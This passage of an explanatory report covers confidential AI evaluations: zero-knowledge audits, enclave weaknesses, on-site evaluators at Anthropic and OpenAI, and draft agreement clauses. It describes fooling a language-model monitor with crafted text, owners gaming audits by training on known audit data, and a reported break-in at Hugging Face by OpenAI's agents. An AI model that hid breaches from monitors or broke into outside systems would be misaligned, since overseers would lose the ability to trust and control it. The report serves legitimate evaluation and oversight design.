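The safest plan would therefore contain the exact wording of every question. A scope check by a language model is weaker protection, because a revealing question can look legitimate. For example, "Did the agent attack a hospital?" sounds like a safety question, but if the simulated company is a hospital, the answer reveals this. If the owner needs to ask a new question during the test, the evaluator should have to approve it, and the plan should limit how many questions the owner can ask in total.

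### Zero-knowledge proofs

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a model's owner could prove that its model answered 90% of a set of questions correctly without revealing the weights. Unlike an enclave, the proof doesn't depend on secret keys in a chip.

#### Why the owner still sees the questions

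Most work on zero-knowledge audits protects only the model's owner. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme called ZkAudit. The owner first publishes commitments, which fix its training data and weights without revealing them, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask the owner to compute a function of the hidden data and weights and prove that the result is correct. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this scheme and a similar one assume the owner can see the entire audit.

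The owner needs the questions because it has to run its model on them to produce the proof. The proof keeps the model secret, but the questions are part of the public statement.

The proof can also be badly misleading if the owner sees the questions too early. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that an owner who knows the audit data in advance can design training data to suit the audit, then train the model honestly and give a valid proof. In one experiment, a model that passed an audit with more than 99% accuracy scored less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable.

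Their remedy is to use audit data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the owner commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test passages. This makes the first result trustworthy, but the owner has then seen the passages. Luck and colleagues doubt that an audit can be secure if it reuses data that the owner has largely learned. An evaluator that wants to use the same questions for years would therefore gain little from such a scheme.

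Zero-knowledge proofs are also slow. *zkLLMPoT* reports taking 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 512-token passage and a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving one passage for each of the 300 virology questions would take about 11 hours, and proving one for each of the 120,000 requests in the cyber evaluation would take about six months on the same equipment. The cyber evaluation would take even longer in practice, because most of its requests would be much longer than 512 tokens and frontier models are far larger.

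These methods may be more useful for confirming that the owner released the model it submitted for testing. Luck and colleagues explain that an owner could commit to a model during the audit and later prove to customers that their answers came from it. Signatures might do this with fewer resources. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs so others can attribute them to a particular set of weights. An evaluator could check those signatures during the test and again after the release.

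#### Proving that encrypted traffic obeys a rule

The proof could also come from the evaluator. *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, 2021) describes how network operators can enforce rules on traffic they can't read. A user's computer sends its encrypted traffic through a checkpoint, along with a proof that the contents follow the network's policy. The proof reveals nothing else about the contents. The method works with TLS 1.3, a standard form of web encryption, and requires no changes to the website at the other end.

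Applying this to an AI evaluation is again an extension. Suppose the agents may look up only websites on an approved list. The evaluator's machines could prove that each encrypted lookup was for a listed website without revealing which one. An independent checkpoint would block any traffic without a proof and report it to the owner.

The rule has to be precise enough for a computer to check, so a list of websites would work but a ban on "attacks" would not. The method also can't hide prompts from an owner that serves the model in the usual way, because the owner receives the prompts and has to decrypt them.

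Speed has been a problem here too. Grubbs and colleagues report delays of tens of seconds in some applications, and users might have to store hundreds of megabytes of data. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Zombie*, reduced the delay by preparing most of each proof while the connection was idle, and describe the result as on "the verge of practicality". For now, an ordinary firewall with a list of permitted addresses can enforce most such rules more simply, provided the owner trusts whoever runs the firewall.

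### How the protection can fail

An enclave reduces the number of people and programs that each side has to trust, but a flaw in what remains can expose everything.

#### Flaws in the software

Attestation covers only what the enclave measures. The security company Trail of Bits found a serious gap in an enclave system that WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a malicious employee at Meta could have used them to load harmful code, and the attestation report would have looked normal. The review found 28 problems, eight of them severe.

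An evaluator should therefore ask which files and settings the measurement leaves out, and have a specialist look for mistakes like this one. That is difficult if part of the code is secret, as it was in the Gemini pilot.

#### Manipulating the monitor

A language model that monitors a test can also make mistakes, including ones that someone causes deliberately. The prototype uses an open model, so anyone can download it and practise on a private copy until they find text that it reliably misjudges. An evaluator's employee could then add this text to a transcript to hide a breach.

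The prototype's developers suggest having several models available and choosing one at random for each check, so that manipulative text would have to fool all of them. They also suggest letting each side add its own secret filter for such text. But if the owner supplies a filter that the evaluator can't inspect, its alarms could reveal information about the test. If the filter secretly raised an alarm at every mention of a particular virus, for example, the owner would learn whether the virus was mentioned, even though the evaluator never approved that question.

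The agent under test could also mislead the monitor, even unintentionally, if the monitor accepted mistaken reasoning like that of the agent at the UK institute. The monitor should run fixed checks on addresses and request numbers alongside the language model, because these checks are much harder to mislead.

#### Physical attacks on the chip

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. Research published in 2025 suggests that this assumption is too strong.

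In an attack called *TEE.fail*, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. SecurityWeek reported that this let the researchers extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. They could also obtain the keys behind attestation, which would let an attacker run an AI model without any protection while attestation reports showed it as protected. The attacker needs physical access to the machine but no help from the chip maker.

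In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan a fix because its enclave technology was never meant to withstand physical attacks. The attack also affects the Intel technology and the Nvidia GPU used in the Gemini pilot.

#### When the owner also runs the cloud

Getting such a device into a guarded data centre would be very difficult for most outsiders but much easier for the company that runs the data centre. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model, ran the data centre and verified the attestation, and part of the code was open only to its own staff. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, and doing so would have risked a scandal for the sake of a benchmark. But the setup would not have protected an evaluator from a dishonest model owner.

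Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would help the evaluator, since the owner would no longer have physical access to the machine, but the other company would then have physical access to a machine holding the owner's weights. An owner might accept this for a small model that is already on sale but refuse it for an unreleased one. The two sides could also choose a host together and pay an independent inspector to check and seal the machine before the test.

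An enclave in the owner's cloud protects well against accidental leaks because it keeps test questions out of ordinary logs and training data. That is probably enough for most benchmarks, but it isn't enough for classified questions or for a test whose result the owner badly wants to change. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is concerned with such material. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one reason for the centre's research on private evaluations. A government evaluator could ask to host the enclave itself, but it would first have to persuade the owner to send the model's weights.

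## Supervising evaluators who work on the owner's premises

A model owner that won't let its weights leave its premises can have the evaluator work there. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to the owner's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. This protects the owner's secrets better than remote access of the same depth, but it can make the evaluator's tests harder to keep confidential, because the evaluator may be working on the owner's laptops, network and accounts.

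### Why deeper access moves evaluators on site

One reason to have evaluators work on the owner's premises is security. To give a remote evaluator deep access, an owner often has to expose credentials over the internet, and an intruder in the evaluator's network might steal them. Charnock and colleagues warn that such an intruder could copy the model's weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. In its own offices, the owner can provide the same tools on machines it manages, in a room it can lock.

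The other reason for working on site is that some questions are about the company as much as the model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the owner would notice one of its own agents misusing the company's computers. The answer depends on which agents the monitoring covers, what permissions those agents have and how quickly staff respond to a flag. The owner could build a copy of these systems for remote testing, but the evaluator would struggle to verify that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change constantly. On site, the evaluator can test the real system and then ask the person who built it why it behaved as it did.

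On-site access for external evaluators is new. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell described on-site evaluation as "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". A year later, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company's internal systems.

Many tests don't require evaluators to work on the owner's premises. Charnock and colleagues note that testing a finished model before release typically requires only an API. An evaluator with 300 fixed questions, for example, would gain little from working on site.

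### What the owner can record

In a remote test, the owner sees the prompts and replies but not the evaluator's staff or machines, whereas on site it can see almost everything. Administrators of a company laptop can usually install software that logs every file the user opens, every search and every command, as well as keystrokes. Badge readers show which rooms the evaluators enter, and the company calendar shows whom they meet.

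Real-time monitoring is therefore much easier. If an evaluator opens a file outside the agreed scope, the owner can block the account within seconds. For several of the rules in the cyber evaluation, by contrast, the owner would have to wait for the evaluator to report a breach.

But anyone who reads the same records can follow the investigation as it develops. Suppose an evaluator searches the incident reports for one week in June, opens one engineer's report four times and books a meeting with that engineer's manager. The owner could guess what the evaluator suspects without reading its notes. If the team under assessment saw this log, it could rehearse its answers or tidy up its records before the evaluator asked for them.

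Any agents the evaluator uses may also leave a record. After the incidents in outside test environments, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. That monitoring would presumably cover an embedded evaluator who used those agents as employees do.

An evaluator working on the owner's premises may have no test set to protect, but it will have hypotheses, working notes, draft conclusions and the names of employees who spoke frankly. An evaluator that does have a reusable test set should avoid loading it onto the owner's computers, especially along with the answer key.

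### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In the first engagement, David Rein of METR tested part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and information. Its staff answered his questions and gave him feedback throughout the three weeks. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic later fixed. None of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

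Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic. Only some of METR's staff received a copy, and it was redacted, so the colleagues best placed to check his reasoning had less information than the company he was assessing. METR published more detailed findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

The redactions are understandable because a list of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone trying to evade it. The evaluator's notes would contain much the same list, so the owner has a legitimate interest in where those notes end up.

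METR doesn't say whether Anthropic logged Rein's activity or could read his notes. Anthropic's staff gave him feedback as he worked, so they probably knew much about his findings before he wrote them up. That was reasonable in a joint exercise to find and fix weaknesses, but it would be a problem in a check of whether the company's public claims were true.

### Six days at OpenAI

The second engagement followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt studied the agents' conduct from inside OpenAI, and describe how they did so in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt took part as a METR contractor and is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

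OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

The investigators planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

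| Visit | Evidence from OpenAI | State of the report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 agent transcripts, then about 200 more, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | No confident conclusions, because the investigators were unsure how complete the data was |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more explanation of how OpenAI had selected them | Much fuller, but with a warning that important events might be missing |
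| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | Nearly complete evidence for the period in scope |

The investigators had narrower access than an employee would. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they had to ask for datasets because they couldn't open OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI told them it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

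According to The Decoder, METR had argued in July that a full independent investigation of such an incident might take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind.

#### How the investigators checked the evidence

An embedded evaluator that depends on the owner to select the evidence needs a way to tell whether anything is missing. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent.

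OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then assembled the larger set of transcripts for the third visit. The investigators again sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them.

Sharing unfinished work helped here. OpenAI read the second draft, which warned that evidence was missing, and then supplied most of it. But the investigators had also sent OpenAI separate proposals on 3 and 13 August, listing the data they wanted. An evaluator could probably get much of the same benefit by sending a list like this without any draft conclusions.

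#### Analysis on the owner's own model

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted free use of the API, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000.

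OpenAI's servers must therefore have handled the investigators' questions about the evidence and the answers. Much of the thinking that an auditor might once have kept in a private notebook was now in prompts to a model that the audited company ran. Wijk and colleagues don't report that anyone at OpenAI read those prompts, and their account of the set-up doesn't mention any logging of the investigators' work.

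An evaluator could avoid this exposure by running an open model on computers it controls in the same building, but that would be difficult at this scale. By the third visit, OpenAI was allowing the investigators to process 400 million tokens a minute, far more than a few machines in an office could handle. For a large investigation, a zero data retention agreement covering the evaluator's analysis account is more realistic, though the evaluator still has to trust the owner to honour it.

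The investigators wrote part of the first draft on OpenAI's premises. The next morning, OpenAI sent it and some supporting material to the investigators' outside accounts, and they finished the draft elsewhere. Their timeline doesn't record whether anyone at OpenAI read the draft before sending it.

#### Control over publication

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

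The evaluators did keep one useful safeguard. At the top of their report, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the text. Such a statement can't restore missing evidence, but it makes it harder for an owner to remove a serious finding without readers knowing.

OpenAI's comments went beyond redaction, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Evaluators rarely discuss this pressure in public. The admission is some evidence that an evaluator's dependence on owners can affect what it writes, although the pressure here came from the need for future access, not from monitoring.

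### What the chief executives promised

After these two engagements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not go as far.

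Amodei's proposed limits on redaction are much tighter than the terms of the OpenAI investigation. Anthropic could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. A company could still argue that many embarrassing facts are commercially sensitive.

A permanent team raises problems that a short visit doesn't. The evaluators may become friendly with the people they assess, or start to see the owner's habits as normal. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings. But those colleagues can check only what the owner allows them to see. The review will be weaker if they receive a redacted report, as colleagues at METR did after the Anthropic exercise.

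### Controls on people inside the building

Charnock and colleagues recommend many of the controls that companies apply to their own staff, plus some for visitors. The last column of this table lists what each control could mean for the evaluator.

| Control | Purpose | Possible cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Company-managed laptops and accounts | Keep sensitive data off outside machines | The owner's administrators may be able to read everything written on them |
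| Least-privilege access | Limit each person to the systems the assessment needs | A request for more access may reveal a new line of inquiry |
| Escorts and separate rooms | Keep evaluators away from unrelated work | An escort sees whom they meet and may hear what they discuss |
| Activity logs and automated alerts | Catch access outside the scope, or misuse of permitted access | The log reveals what interests the evaluator |
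| Screening of outgoing material | Stop code, data and other secrets from leaving | The person who screens it may read unfinished findings |
| Vetting and cooling-off periods | Make it less likely that secrets reach a competitor | The start may be slower and recruitment harder |

Some of these controls are more important for on-site work than for a remote test. Evaluators may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see a screen unrelated to their work. Employees may also tell them more in an informal conversation than in a formal interview. Still, Charnock and colleagues think that, with strict enough rules, evaluators could in some respects be less of a risk to trade secrets than employees, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

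If evaluators can't take copies away, the owner also has less reason to withhold documents and may
 let them see more. This may suit an evaluator that needs to read widely but take away only its conclusions.

#### Escorts and interviews

Escorts make sense in a server room but not in an interview with staff. Staff may hold back if a representative of management is listening, and some of the most useful information could be concerns they haven't raised with their managers. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluators' presence alone could make staff censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere. An escort in the room would probably make this worse. The escort could instead bring the evaluator to the interview and wait outside.

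#### Tests of live safeguards

A test of the owner's monitoring may set off real alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the owner tag the evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter out the resulting alerts. But if everyone who handles alerts can see the tag, the test won't show how they would respond to a real alert. The owner could instead let only a small group read the tags, like the control team in a European bank test. That group would step in only if the response started to disrupt the company's work.

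#### The risk of too much control

Evaluators need the freedom to follow up on what they find. Charnock and colleagues warn that very restrictive terms could prevent this, and that the assessment could lose independence or credibility if the owner has too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work.

Under that standard, the owner still decides what counts as similar work. An agreement can make the standard easier to check by naming a job, such as a senior member of the internal risk-assessment team, and listing the systems that someone in that job can open. The evaluator could then compare its own permissions with the list on the first day.

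### How other fields supervise outsiders

Several older forms of inspection face the same conflict between access and secrecy. Charnock and colleagues summarise the relevant rules in four fields.

INFCIRC/153 sets out what must be in the agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in the facilities a country has declared, and the country may have its representatives accompany them. The country must also consent to each inspector, a requirement meant partly to protect industrial secrets.

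**Source code in patent cases.** A company in a US patent lawsuit may have to show its source code to the other side. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, the reviewers read the code on the owner's secured computers, at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They can't take copies away, and someone logs every inspection.

When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank must give the inspectors secured offices and individual workstations in a room that locks. The inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. The inspection follows a scope and timetable set beforehand, and any outside members of the team sign individual confidentiality agreements.

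**Research on sensitive data.** A trusted research environment is a secure system that lets approved researchers analyse health records or official statistics without taking the underlying data away. The operator can check whether their activity fits the approved project, and it screens their results before release.

These rules differ in how closely the host may watch. The host may accompany nuclear inspectors wherever they go. Bank inspectors get a lockable room where they can work apart from the bank's staff. The patent and research rules focus on what leaves the building. An AI model's owner could combine these approaches by accompanying evaluators near sensitive equipment, giving them a private room to work in, and checking what they take out.

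They also differ in who has authority over the host. A court backs the patent reviewers, the bank inspectors work for the bank's supervisor, and the IAEA acts under an agreement the country has signed. Researchers have no such authority and can use the data only on the operator's terms.

Embedded AI evaluators do the work of inspectors, but in a voluntary assessment they have about as much bargaining power as those researchers. The owner can usually end the assessment if it dislikes a question. There may be no court or regulator already involved, so the agreement has to name someone to settle disputes.

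Charnock and colleagues don't explain who may read the visitors' notes in these four fields, or how each field's rules resolve disagreements. Anyone drafting an agreement for AI evaluations should check the original rules on both points before copying a clause.

### Who should read the evaluator's notes

An owner has good reason to want to see an evaluator's notes, because they might contain a secret, such as a training method or a security weakness, and a careless evaluator could lose them. The evaluator also has good reason to refuse, because its notes may name an employee who criticised a manager, record a suspicion that later turns out to be wrong, or show which claim it plans to test next.

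Limiting the size of the notes protects the weights but not ideas. Fifty pages at 300 words each come to about 90 kilobytes of text, a negligible fraction of the size of a large model's weights. But a single sentence can describe a valuable training method, and an evaluator can remember it without writing it down. Reading the notes would therefore do little to stop someone determined to pass on an idea. Confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods suit that problem better.

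Notes are more dangerous when they contain exact details that few people could remember, such as access keys, network addresses or long passages of code. Software can scan notes for many of these details without anyone reading the rest of the text.

Charnock and colleagues mention two ways to restrict notes: review by lawyers, and escrow, in which a third party holds the notes. If the owner's lawyers review them, the owner's side still learns what the evaluator thinks. Escrow protects confidentiality better, particularly if the holder is a trusted intermediary that both sides chose. It also preserves the notes in case somebody later challenges the findings.

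Neither method guarantees secrecy in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a US federal court ordered the bank to produce its security consultant's report. A court could similarly demand an AI evaluator's notes. The agreement could require whoever receives such a demand to tell the other side, if the law allows it, and to ask the court to keep the notes confidential.

#### Keeping notes off the owner's laptop

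An owner's promise not to read evaluators' notes is hard to check if the notes are on a company laptop. Encrypting them doesn't solve this, because the owner's software could record the screen or the password as the evaluator types it.

Paper is enough for interviews and rough ideas. For longer work, the two sides could buy a new laptop with its wireless hardware removed. They would inspect it together, and the evaluator would set the password. The laptop would stay in the evaluators' locked room until the end of the assessment, so the owner wouldn't have to worry about evaluators carrying copies out of the building each day.

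At the end, a program that both sides had approved would scan the files for keys, code and other agreed items. An independent reviewer would read only the passages it flagged. If a passage contained a secret, the evaluator could delete it or replace it with a general description. This check wouldn't catch every secret in ordinary prose, so the owner would accept some risk in return for an assessment that outsiders are more likely to trust.

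### Clauses for an on-site agreement

Suppose three evaluators will spend four weeks checking how a company responds to warnings about its internal agents. The agreement could include these clauses. The time limits are only examples.

1. **Access.** Each evaluator has a separate account with the permissions of a named internal job. The owner answers requests for more within one working day and gives a written reason for any refusal.
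2. **Logging.** The owner logs each log-in, each system the evaluator opens and the amount of data copied. It doesn't record keystrokes, screens or conversations.
3. **Who sees the log.** Software raises an alert if an evaluator opens a system outside the scope. Two named security employees can read the log, but they can't share it with the teams under assessment.
4. **Notes.** The evaluators keep their notes on paper or on the separate laptop. The owner doesn't read them, and an independent reviewer checks passages that the exit scan flags.
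5. **Interviews.** Escorts wait outside. Managers don't ask employees what they told the evaluators, and employees can request a meeting without going through a manager.
6. **Requests for evidence.** The evaluators can ask for data without explaining what they suspect. The owner describes how it selected the data, so that the evaluators can test whether anything is missing.
7. **Draft findings.** The owner first sees the findings on an agreed date, unless the evaluators discover a danger that needs immediate action. It can then correct factual errors and request redactions on listed grounds.
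8. **Publication.** The evaluators decide what the report concludes. They mark each redaction and state whether it affects a conclusion.
9. **Disputes.** The owner can suspend an account at once if it suspects a breach, but it has to identify the rule and the log entry. The independent reviewer decides within a day whether to restore access.

The second and third clauses reveal some information, because a log of systems still shows roughly where the evaluators are looking, though it reveals less than a log of searches. The evaluators can obscure this by asking for a wide range of records at the start, including some they don't expect to need. That takes more of the owner's time and works only if the owner grants broad access.

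The log may also help the evaluators. If the owner accuses them of opening a secret project's files, a complete record can show that they didn't. They should therefore receive a copy of their own entries each day, while they still remember what they did and can challenge a mistake.

The evaluators will also want to know who has read their log. The owner's system could record each time an employee opens it and send that record to the independent reviewer. If the head of the team under assessment had opened the log, the reviewer could tell the evaluators in time for them to change their plans. An administrator with enough control over the system might be able to open the log without being recorded, which is another reason to keep the most sensitive notes off the owner's machines.
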